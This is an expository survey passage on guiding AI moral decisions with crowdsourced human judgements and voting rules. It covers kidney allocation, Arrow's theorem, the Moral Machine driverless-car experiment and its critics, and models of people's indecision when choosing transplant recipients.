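# Using human moral judgements and voting to guide the moral decisions of AI systems

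## The problem and the basic ideas of voting theory

Some computer systems already help make decisions that most people would call moral, such as which patient receives a donated organ. One way to guide them is to ask many people which outcome is morally better, fit statistical models to the answers, and combine the models by voting. Researchers have tried this for kidney allocation, driverless cars, food donation and language models. The experiments that collect people's answers come from moral psychology, and the voting comes from social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences or judgements into one decision. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda founded that theory in the eighteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* dates its takeoff to the twentieth, with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black.

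### One kidney and two patients

A kidney exchange serves patients whose bodies would reject a kidney from their own willing living donor. These patient-donor pairs swap donors. Suppose one pair has a patient of blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other pairs each have a type-B patient and a type-A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both, so one type-B patient gets a kidney and the other keeps waiting. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. They note that with standard software, the choice between the two patients depends on details of the program that solves the matching problem.

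To find moral reasons for choosing between patients, Freedman and colleagues recruited 289 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them which of two fictional patients should receive a single kidney. The eight patients differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and other illness (none, or skin cancer in remission). Each participant judged all 28 pairs. Participants chose the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other illness in 94.0 percent of that patient's comparisons. They chose the 70-year-old who had five drinks a day and skin cancer in remission in 6.4 percent.

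Other choices look harder, such as whether to give the kidney to a 70-year-old who rarely drank and is otherwise healthy or to a 30-year-old who drank heavily and has had cancer. The older patient won 56.1 percent of comparisons and the younger won 43.5 percent, but each figure is an average over seven opponents, so it doesn't show how people voted on this pair.

People cannot simply make this choice themselves, because it is part of calculating the best set of swaps, a very hard computational problem once three or more pairs can trade in a ring. Real exchanges handle the moral choice with numerical weights, which a committee often sets ad hoc. In the US-wide exchange, the weights reflect which hospital registered the pair and whether the patient has ever donated an organ, among many other factors. Freedman and colleagues used their survey only to break ties between solutions that give the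 same, maximum number of transplants, and they did not recommend that any exchange adopt their numbers.

A designer who wants something better than a committee's habits cannot look up the right answer. Logic, reasoning under uncertainty and strategic decision-making all have well-defined mathematical frameworks, but moral reasoning has no broadly accepted one (Conitzer, *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*). *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) calls the lack of a formal statement of true ethical principles arguably the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions. Philosophers have moral theories, but they disagree, and the theories do not turn easily into code. To follow the rule "don't kill", for example, a machine would first have to work out which movements amount to killing (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016,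 *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*). The rule "save the most lives" does not settle who gets the kidney, because both ways of breaking the tie save the same number.

### The trolley problem

The practice of studying morality through small invented choices owes much to the trolley problem. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can let it hit five people or steer it onto a track where it will hit one. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later added variants. In the best known, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the tram's path. Many people who would steer the tram would not push the man, although both choices sacrifice one person to save five, and philosophers have since argued about what, if anything, justifies the difference.

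Psychologists turned these cases into moral judgement experiments, in which ordinary people say which of several outcomes or actions is morally better while the researchers change one feature at a time and count the answers. According to Greene and colleagues, most people feel some conflict in the footbridge case but lean against pushing. The researchers link the refusal to the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion, and the wish to save the most lives to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in more deliberate thinking. A third region seems to weigh the two responses against each other. These findings concern how people decide and don't establish which response is right.

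The trolley cases show why designers who build a machine on people's moral judgements need to describe the dilemmas carefully. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) consider a runaway train that will kill one person unless someone diverts it, in which case it will kill one other person. If a designer records only who lives and who dies, the two options differ only in which person dies. Yet many people see a large difference between allowing a death and causing one. Conitzer and colleagues propose marking one option as "passive", so that this difference at least appears in the data. The wording of a dilemma, and even its place in a series, can also change people's answers. The designer then has to decide whether the machine should copy or remove such effects, which depends on whether the aim is to predict human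 judgements or to make coherent ones.

### The proposal that models should vote

Two position papers introduced voting to this problem. Greene and colleagues considered groups of people and machines that must decide together. They worried that merely adding up everyone's preferences could produce an outcome that violates every ethical principle, and they asked whether such principles could enter the vote as the preferences of an extra "dummy" participant or had to be treated separately as constraints. The idea of having models of people cast the votes came from Conitzer and colleagues, who raised it as one of several options for a society that disagrees. A designer could adopt the values of one person or group, keep only the values that everyone shares, or infer many people's moral values and let the resulting models vote on the alternatives. An alternative is one of the outcomes a person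 or machine must choose among, described by its features.

They argued that a machine trained on human judgements might be morally better than humans, because individuals' idiosyncratic mistakes may cancel out when many people's judgements are combined. They were replying to the worry that such a machine could never be better.

Condorcet had worked out the arithmetic behind this hope in 1785. Suppose a right answer exists and each of 101 judges finds it 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. Then the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, the same calculation makes the majority wrong about 98 percent of the time. So the argument needs people to be right more often than not, and it needs their errors to be largely independent. A prejudice that most people share will not wash out; voting will entrench it. The word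 "idiosyncratic" carries a good deal of weight in the proposal, and whether moral errors are mostly of that kind is an empirical question that the 2017 paper did not try to settle. (It also takes for granted that there is a right answer to be wrong about.)

Greene and colleagues saw a further difficulty in the number and structure of the alternatives. An ordinary election has many voters and a few candidates, and nobody needs to break the candidates down into features. A machine may face a huge number of possible alternatives, each a combination of features such as age and health, so no voter could rank them all in advance. The proposal therefore needs models of people as well as their answers.

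### Rankings, profiles and three voting rules

A ranking orders the alternatives from best to worst. It must compare every pair of alternatives, and it must be consistent, so anyone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. A profile is the list of everyone's rankings. A voting rule takes any profile and returns one or more winners.

With two patients there is little to argue about, since the natural rule is to follow the majority. Three common rules that differ in general all reduce to it:

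- Under **plurality**, the alternative with the most first places wins.
- Under the **Borda rule**, an alternative earns one point from a voter for every other alternative that the voter ranks below it, and the highest total wins. With four alternatives a first place is worth 3 points, a second place 2, a third 1 and a last place 0.
- Under the **Copeland rule**, an alternative scores by how many others it beats in head-to-head majority votes.

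With more patients, different voting rules can pick different winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates, who could be patients waiting for one kidney. Three voters rank them A-B-C-D, five A-C-B-D, seven B-D-C-A and six C-B-D-A.

| Patient | First places (plurality) | Points (Borda) | Head-to-head wins (Copeland) |
|---|---|---|---|
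| A | **8** | 24 | 0 |
| B | 7 | **44** | 2 |
| C | 6 | 38 | **3** |
| D | 0 | 20 | 1 |

Patient A wins under plurality, although 13 of the 21 voters put A last. C beats each of the others head to head, so C is the Condorcet winner. But C beats B by only 11 votes to 10, and B beats D by 21 votes to 0 while C beats D by only 14 to 7, so B wins under Borda's count. Condorcet and Borda disagreed about who should win in such cases, and their followers still do.

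So the same 21 opinions can lead to any of three people getting the kidney, depending on the voting rule. Collecting more opinions would not help a designer choose between the rules. That choice is partly moral, and someone has to make it before the machine can act.

### The Condorcet cycle

Sometimes no patient beats all the others. Suppose three voters each care about one thing. The first ranks patients by youth and gets A-B-C. The second ranks them by how little they drank and gets B-C-A. The third goes by the absence of other illness and gets C-A-B. Now take the patients two at a time:

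- A beats B by 2 to 1, with the votes of the first and third voters.
- B beats C by 2 to 1, with the votes of the first and second.
- C beats A by 2 to 1, with the votes of the second and third.

Three voters can each rank patients A, B and C consistently for a kidney, while majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This inconsistency in the group's preferences is called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever patient gets the kidney, two of the three voters would rather have given it to the same other patient.

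The three rules above all return a three-way tie, because A, B and C each have one first place, three Borda points and one head-to-head win. A machine that held the head-to-head votes in sequence would get a winner, but the winner would depend on the order, which a programmer could choose without realising that it decides the outcome. If A meets B first, A goes through and then loses to C. If B meets C first, A wins, and if C meets A first, B wins.

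### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps some cleverer procedure avoids the trouble. Kenneth Arrow, an economist who was then a graduate student, took up this question around 1950, and he did not go through the known rules one by one. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable procedure should meet and asked which procedures meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions in their modern form, which in plain words are these:

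- **Unrestricted domain.** The procedure works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone ranks one alternative above another, the collective ranking does too.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
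- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective ranking of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three alternatives and at least two people, no procedure meets all five.

Majority voting on pairs fails only on social ordering, as the cycle shows. The Borda rule always gives an ordering, but it fails on independence. In the 21-voter example, suppose that the seven voters with the ranking B-D-C-A move D below C. C gains seven points and now beats B by 45 to 44, so the kidney goes to C instead of B. This happens even though no voter has changed their mind about B and C, and D would not have received the kidney in either case.

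Arrow's result shows that, with three or more alternatives, no procedure meets every condition on every possible profile. It does not mean that every profile causes trouble, and with only two alternatives, majority voting meets all five conditions. Some readers, following the political scientist William Riker, have concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, but that seems too strong.

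It also leaves room for a procedure that gives up one of the conditions. Unrestricted domain is a natural one to drop, because people's actual rankings may have some structure. Duncan Black showed that majorities cannot cycle if the alternatives lie along a line, say from youngest to oldest, and each voter has a favourite point on it and likes alternatives less the further they lie from that point on either side. The profile behind the Condorcet cycle is not of this kind, as Morreau remarks in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. On such a line nobody ranks the middle one of three patients last, but in the cycle each patient comes last for somebody, so none can be the middle one. Voters who weigh age, drinking and illness differently may well have rankings that don't fit any such line.

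Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) show in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* that if people's rankings come from certain kinds of statistical model, many well-known voting rules have desirable properties and all pick the same winner. This helps the designer of an automated system only to the extent that the model accurately describes the voters.

Another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to collect more than rankings. Voters could grade each patient, or report how strongly they prefer one to another. Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people. Sen later extended the framework to allow such comparisons. Most moral judgement experiments do not collect grades or strength of preference. They rely on pairwise comparisons, which ask a person to choose between two alternatives,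 and a single choice does not show whether the person was nearly indifferent or appalled by the other option.

Arrow called his conditions value judgements. They concern whether a collective decision is coherent and responsive to people. A procedure could meet that standard even if all the people it served were wrong about who should get a kidney.

Besides choosing a voting rule, the builders of a working system have to ask people about particular cases, model their answers well enough to predict their judgements on new cases, combine the models, and let the machine act on the result. Noothigattu and colleagues did this for driverless cars, using answers from a website called the Moral Machine. Once the machine makes choices, someone still has to compare them with people's choices and justify letting public judgement decide at all.

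## What people chose in driverless-car dilemmas

Driverless cars seemed to give the trolley problem a practical use. A car whose brakes fail may have to hit somebody, and its software needs a rule for what to do, even if the rule is only to keep going straight. Manufacturers have to write that rule in advance, so researchers began asking the public what it should be.

### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

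In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) reported six online surveys about a car that can save pedestrians only by killing its passenger. For each survey, they recruited between 182 and 451 US residents through Mechanical Turk, paid them 25 cents each, and excluded the roughly 10 percent who failed an easy question about the traffic scene.

In the first survey, 76 percent thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated the most moral way to program such cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Average approval of the sacrifice was 23 percent when it would save only one pedestrian, and it rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

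In the third survey, participants imagined themselves in the car with a family member. They still rated sacrificing the passengers above the midpoint of the morality scale, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would do so was 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. The program that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points when they judged its morality, 50 when they considered it for other people's cars, and 33 when they considered buying a car that used it.

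Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, yet each would rather ride in a car that protects its passengers. Governments often solve such problems by law, as with compulsory vaccination. But the participants mostly disapproved of such a law, and their median likelihood of buying a driverless car fell from 59 without regulation to 21 with it. If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, a law that requires them to sacrifice passengers could therefore delay their adoption and cause more deaths than it prevents. That conclusion rests on what people said they would do about a product they could not yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap may not last.

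In the surveys, the same participants gave different answers when asked what is moral and what they would buy. A vote on the moral question would therefore produce cars that many of the voters say they would avoid, so the choice of question can affect the outcome as much as the choice of voting rule.

### The Moral Machine

These surveys varied only a few features at a time. For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues turned the dilemmas into an online game to find out how people weigh many features against each other. They launched it in English in June 2016 and later translated it into nine other languages. The game went viral, and more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

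Each dilemma shows a car whose brakes have suddenly failed and which must either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy inside the car. The user answers "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes.

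Each group contains one to five characters from a set of 20. The set includes ordinary men and women, a baby in a pushchair, children, elderly people, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, athletes, large people, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

Dilemmas come in sessions of 13. Twelve of them test six attributes, two dilemmas for each: species, number of characters, age, gender, fitness and social status. In an age dilemma, for instance, the site puts younger characters on one side and the same number of older characters, of matching gender, on the other. The thirteenth dilemma is entirely random. Three further attributes vary within the other twelve:

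- which group dies if the car stays on course;
- whether both groups are pedestrians or one of them is in the car;
- whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, crossing illegally, or crossing where there is no signal.

There are 1,421,927 ways to choose the characters. The three further attributes have 2, 3 and 3 options, which brings the total to about 26 million dilemmas. Hardly anyone would see the same one twice, so the researchers needed a way to summarise millions of answers to mostly different questions.

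### How to read an AMCE

The study used the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that people spare a group when one of its attributes changes. For age, the AMCE is the probability that people spare a young group minus the probability that they spare an elderly one, averaged over everything else that varies.

In an invented example, 1,000 people see a child crossing legally and an old man crossing illegally, and 850 spare the child. Another 1,000 see the same two characters with the signals reversed, and 640 spare the child. The effect of age is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 in the first case and 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 in the second. The AMCE for age is the average of the two, 0.49.

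Awad and colleagues found an average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.49 for age in the Moral Machine data. One group always survives, so this means that people spared the younger group in roughly 74.5 percent of the age dilemmas and the older group in 25.5 percent. The AMCE for staying on course was only 0.06, or a split of about 53 to 47. The site assigned the attributes at random, so these differences reflect the attributes themselves and not other factors correlated with them.

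An AMCE does not show how opinion is divided. A value of 0.49 could arise if nearly everybody leaned towards the young, or if 49 percent of people always spared the young and the other 51 percent ignored age, since people who ignore age will spare the younger group half the time by chance.

It also depends on which dilemmas the researchers include. In the main data the young always faced the old. If half of the age dilemmas had instead set young against young or old against old, people would have spared each group in those dilemmas half the time on average. The AMCE for age would then have dropped to about 0.245 without anyone changing their mind. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that such a mix would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species, and increase those of the law, staying on course and being a passenger. If a programmer used the AMCEs as moral weights in a car,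 those weights would partly reflect the website's choice of dilemmas.

### The main preferences

People's three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They also tended to spare pedestrians who crossed legally over those who did not, and executives over homeless people. They had weaker preferences for sparing fit people over large ones, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers, and for keeping the car on course.

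Awad and colleagues compared individual characters using the random dilemmas in which a character stood alone on one side. The probability that people spared a girl was 0.15 higher than for an adult man or woman, and the probability that they spared a cat was 0.16 lower. People most often spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They spared the criminal less often than the dog but more often than the cat.

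These results only partly agree with official policy. In 2017 a German government commission proposed ethical rules for driverless cars. The rules put human life above animal life, as the users did, and left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. But they prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences on the site. Awad and colleagues say that a government that refuses to favour children should expect a backlash when a driverless car kills some, though they do not say that governments must follow the users.

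Of the users, 492,921 also answered questions about themselves. Their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices. None of these traits reversed a preference or shifted one by as much as 0.1. For example, both men and women spared female characters more often, but the preference was stronger among women.

### Three clusters of countries

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, computed the nine AMCEs for each, and let an algorithm group countries with similar results. Three clusters came out:

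- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe;
- an Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia;
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories with a history of French influence.

The preferences for sparing young people and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Users in the Southern cluster also favoured women and fit people more strongly than others did, but their preference for humans over pets was weaker. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and people crossing legally were each about equally strong in all three clusters. The same clusters appeared when the researchers analysed only users who relied on the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so differences in language probably do not explain the clusters.

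The clusters can look further apart than they are. Before grouping the countries, the researchers rescaled each AMCE by how much it varies between countries, so an attribute on which countries barely differ counted as much as one on which they differ widely. That makes sense for finding groups of similar countries, but the resulting clusters don't show that users from different clusters would often disagree about what a particular car should do.

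Several preferences were related to the economies and cultures of the countries:

| Preference | Where it was stronger |
|---|---|
| Sparing more characters | Individualistic cultures |
| Sparing the young | Individualistic cultures, compared with collectivistic ones |
| Sparing those who cross legally | Richer countries and those with a stronger rule of law |
| Sparing people of high status | Countries with more economic inequality |
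| Sparing women | Countries where women have better prospects of health and survival |

Awad and colleagues take these patterns as a sign that the data measure something real, which seems fair, since random clicking would not correlate with national income. They do not claim to know the causes. The pattern for status poses a difficulty for anyone who wants a machine to follow local opinion. People may value the rich more because they live with inequality, and the car's choice of whom to hit would then reflect an existing injustice.

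### Trolley problems in 42 countries

The same website offered a "Classic" mode with three traditional trolley problems. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 people who completed all three, with at least 200 from each country. In Switch, the choice is whether to divert a runaway vehicle from five people towards one. In Footbridge, it is whether to push someone into the vehicle's path to save the five. Loop is like Switch, except that the side track leads back to the five, so they survive only because the one person's body stops the vehicle.

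On average across countries, 81 percent of people chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Awad and colleagues think this consistency points to basic features of human thinking rather than local norms.

Levels of acceptance differed a lot between countries, especially in Footbridge. Because the average in Footbridge is so close to half, a majority vote on whether to push would have different results in different countries. A designer could expect people everywhere to find pushing harder to accept than switching, but not to agree on whether to push.

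The figure of 51 percent is also surprisingly high, since most people are thought to tend to oppose pushing. The sample was young, and approval of such sacrifices has risen in recent decades, to about 45 to 60 percent among people born after 1990. Awad and colleagues accept that other unusual features of the sample could also have raised the figure.

The researchers were most interested in relational mobility, a measure of how easily people in a society can find new friends and partners. People in societies with higher relational mobility accepted the sacrifice more often, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. The proposed explanation is that people distrust those who would sacrifice one person to save several, so holding that view is riskier where friends are hard to replace. But the evidence of distrust came from Western societies, where relational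 mobility is high, and nobody had shown that the view damages a person's reputation elsewhere. If the explanation is right, some of the answers reflect which views are socially safe to hold, as well as what people would conclude on their own.

### Who answered

Neither website sample represents the people who will share the road with driverless cars. About 70 percent of the Moral Machine's users were men, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. In the trolley study, 36 percent of those who described themselves were young, college-educated men. Millions of answers make the AMCEs very precise but don't correct the bias that arises because users chose to take part.

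Awad and colleagues tested how much the demographics of their American users affected the results. They sorted these users into 300 groups by age, gender, income and education, and reweighted each group to match its share in census data. If young men with degrees made up 40 percent of the users but 10 percent of the population, each of their answers would get a weight of one quarter. Twenty groups had no users, but they made up less than 4 percent of the census sample. Reweighting hardly changed the strongest effects, and only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much.

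This is only partly reassuring, because the method assumes that a 60-year-old woman who plays a viral game about car crashes thinks like other 60-year-old women with the same income and education. That may not be true, and the researchers made the correction for only one country.

The worldwide AMCEs weight countries by how many of their people visited the site, which gives the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France a large influence. Weighting every country equally would make Luxembourg count as much as India, and weighting by population would give India and China far more influence than they had. Awad and colleagues find each option defensible but open to criticism. So the "global" preferences already depend on a decision about how to count people's responses, similar to deciding how to count votes in an election.

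Small studies with other participants have reproduced part of the pattern. In a 2025 laboratory experiment, *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, 34 people judged the original Moral Machine images. They preferred to save more characters over fewer, humans over pets and pedestrians over passengers. They stayed on course slightly more often than they swerved, but the difference was not statistically significant, as expected with only 34 people and an effect that was tiny even among millions. A 2026 study, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compares language models' AMCEs on these dilemmas with the human ones.

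### Certain deaths and uncertain risks

In a Moral Machine dilemma, everyone the car hits dies, everyone else survives, and the car can identify children and criminals with certainty. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but needed them to keep the project manageable. Real cars would face cases more like one that Bonnefon and colleagues describe, in which a car can avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall. The passenger is safe if the car does not swerve, but is more likely to survive hitting the wall than the rider is to survive the collision. The Moral Machine's dilemmas did not include such risks, so its results don't show how people would weigh a small risk to one person against a larger risk to another.

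de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, ran four experiments that brought in risk of injury. Participants programmed their own car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most still chose the pedestrians, but the risk they perceived changed their choices in important ways. A rule that people endorse when every death is certain may therefore lose support when the probabilities change.

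In a more recent study, *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked nearly 11,000 people in eight countries how a car should distribute risk among road users in ordinary traffic, where a small change of position within the lane makes one person safer and another less safe. Most people considered both the likelihood and severity of an accident, and their preferences were strikingly similar across countries. This result is much more encouraging for anyone hoping to program cars by public agreement, and it concerns something cars do all the time. But it doesn't show that the Moral Machine's clusters were not real, because people may agree about lane position and still disagree about whether to kill the old or the young.

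Other researchers have turned to everyday driving for similar reasons. NC State (2025) announced a study by Michael Pflanzer and colleagues on low-stakes traffic decisions, which the researchers think work on trolley-like crashes has neglected. *Goodness behind a wheel* extends the approach to realistic traffic simulations.

### The missing third answer

The Moral Machine makes people choose whom to kill and gives them no way to say that a person's age or gender should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this format makes people appear to want cars to discriminate.

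The researchers tested the idea on 2,352 people from samples that roughly matched the US and UK populations. They asked about one attribute at a time instead of showing whole crashes. For example, they asked whether cars should kill children to save elderly people or the reverse. A randomly chosen half of the participants had only those two answers. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

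When people had two answers to choose from, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's, and 87.7 percent chose to save women over men. When a third answer let them treat both groups equally, 97.9 percent chose it for men and women, and about 80 percent chose it for children and the elderly. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

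In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray checked whether people liked the third answer only because it did not mention killing. This time, the answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the personal feature in question. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9 percent of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as how many people are in danger, to a car that also considers who they are.

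They also imagine a version of the Moral Machine in which people must choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. The same reasoning seems to apply to the preference for executives over homeless people.

The Moral Machine researchers replied in *Nature* alongside the comment. They agreed that the method of asking affects the result, but pointed out that users who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and chosen on other grounds. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. The arithmetic supports this. If 80 percent of users had ignored age and the other 20 percent had always spared the young, the AMCE would have been 0.20. It was actually 0.49, so at most 51 percent could have ignored age, if everyone made the same number of decisions. But people may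 favour the child when choosing between two pictures and still reject a rule requiring every car to do the same.

The reply also objected to the wording, because "treat equally" is an attractive label for a policy that could also be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. In the second study, where the third answer mentioned killing, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. That is a large effect for a change in wording, although equality stayed well ahead on gender, fitness and status.

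Finally, the paper presents its authors' own unpublished data. After their 13 dilemmas, users could set a slider for each attribute, with younger lives at one end, for example, and older lives at the other. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the most common setting was equal treatment for gender, fitness, staying on course, and passengers against pedestrians. For species, number, age and crossing legally, the most common setting favoured one side, consistent with the strong preferences users had shown in the dilemmas. For status, the most common setting was equal treatment, although users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas.

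The sliders are better evidence than the dilemmas on this point, because they let people say that an attribute shouldn't matter. But each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference from the dilemmas, so someone who had just spared several children started with the age slider set to favour the young. Counting only the sliders that users had moved gave a similar pattern, but a starting point can influence even people who move away from it.

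The two sets of results disagree less than the exchange suggests. In both, people favoured saving more lives, and both suggest that most people do not want cars to consider gender, fitness or status. The results conflict mainly on age, and to a lesser extent on obeying the law. On age, Bigman and Gray have the better samples and the Moral Machine team has the less loaded question, but neither advantage seems decisive.

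Later researchers have started to include the third answer. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), people discuss whether a car should put passengers first, put pedestrians first or treat all lives equally, and the researchers describe the last option as randomisation. Bigman and Gray's third study instead offered a car that ignores who people are but still counts them. If one person stands on one side and five on the other, the car that counts will save the five, while a car that draws lots with equal chances will kill the five half the time. People who choose "treat equally" may have either car in mind, and a programmer would have to know which one.

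## Indecision and changing answers in kidney-allocation experiments

Kidney allocation became the second main test case for this research, and it avoids some problems of the driverless-car dilemmas. Kidneys really are scarce. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, put the number of people who need a transplant at around 100,000, compared with about 22,000 transplants in 2020. Researchers can describe a patient with a few attributes, and the stakeholders are easy to identify: the patients, and the doctors and policymakers who decide such cases now. Either answer gives the kidney to someone, so neither resembles staying on course in a trolley problem.

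The participants, however, were members of the public recruited online, not these stakeholders, and McElfresh and colleagues warn against treating their results as guidance for transplant policy. The experiments are more useful as tests of the method, because they check whether people have a preference between the two patients and whether they would give the same answer if asked again later. Most surveys of this kind assume both.

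### When people can decline to choose

Bigman and Gray had added a third answer to questions about driverless cars, and McElfresh and colleagues did something similar for single decisions about who should get a kidney. They showed people 15 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependent children. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, while another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin".

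The second group, which could choose to flip a coin, did so in 275 of its 930 answers, or about 30 percent. On one question, the first group, which did not have that option, favoured one patient by 54 votes to 6. In the second group, 22 people chose that patient, 5 chose the other and 35 chose the coin.

Counting these answers as votes requires deciding what a coin flip means. If it means that the two patients are equally deserving, each flip should count as half a vote for each. One could also ignore the flips and count only the other answers. McElfresh and colleagues tested whether either method would reproduce the result of the forced choice, in which 83.4 percent of all votes went to the more popular patient of each pair. The share was 88.7 percent when flips were ignored and 77.3 percent when they were split. Both differences from the forced choice were statistically significant, but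 the test seems to treat every vote as independent even though each person cast 15, which would overstate the strength of the evidence.

The true figure lies between the two. If both groups held the same views overall, about 71 percent of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient once people had to choose. Many people who would rather flip a coin therefore lean one way, but they don't think their leaning should decide who gets the kidney. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker when they must choose, but most would rather flip a coin if they can.

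To show why the option to abstain matters, the researchers imagine a vote that X wins 10 to 6 under forced choice but loses 5 to 4 when seven people abstain. In their data, however, the same patient came out ahead in both groups on all 15 questions, so the option to flip a coin changed only the margins. The margins still matter to a designer fitting a model to the answers, because a model that learns from a 54 to 6 vote will treat a small difference in drinking as a strong reason to deny someone a kidney.

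### Five explanations for the coin flip

Psychologists and philosophers have suggested several reasons why people decline to choose, and McElfresh and colleagues turned them into five models. In each model, a person gives every patient a score by weighting and adding up the patient's attributes. The person then scores the three possible answers (A, B or the coin), random noise shifts each of these scores, and the person gives the answer with the highest total. This is a random utility model. If the scores before the noise are S<sub>A</sub>, S<sub>B</sub> and S<sub>coin</sub>, the probability of choosing A is

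e^S<sub>A</sub> / (e^S<sub>A</sub> + e^S<sub>B</sub> + e^S<sub>coin</sub>).

The models differ in how they score the answers. In the near-tie model, A's score is the amount by which patient A beats patient B, B's score is the negative of that amount, and the coin has a fixed score that acts as a threshold. If A's lead and the threshold are both 1, the person will choose A 47 percent of the time, the coin 47 percent and B 6 percent. If A's lead grows to 3, the coin's share drops to 12 percent.

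To compare the models, the researchers ran a larger survey in which each person judged 40 random pairs. They fitted each model to half of each person's answers and tested it on the other half. For people who had no coin, they assumed that anyone who wanted to flip would either reconsider until they preferred a patient or pick one at random. The table shows how many people's remaining answers each model predicted best. It leaves out 26 people who had the coin but never used it.

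| Model | When the person wants to flip a coin | Best for, with a coin (106 people) | Best for, without a coin (132 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | The patients' scores are close | 29 | 26 |
| Large gap | The scores are far apart | 11 | 31 |
| Both undeserving | Both scores are low | 8 | 1 |
| Both deserving | Both scores are high | 22 | 1 |
| Conflict | Neither patient is better on every attribute | 0 | 2 |
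| Standard choice model | No theory of indecision | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | No pattern | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | No theory of indecision | 30 | 61 |

Among people who could flip a coin, near-ties were the most common explanation, fitting 29 people, but the other four explanations together fitted 41. Some people seem to flip because they think both patients deserve the kidney. The large-gap model did surprisingly well, though McElfresh and colleagues admit that it isn't intuitive, since it predicts that people hesitate when one patient is clearly ahead.

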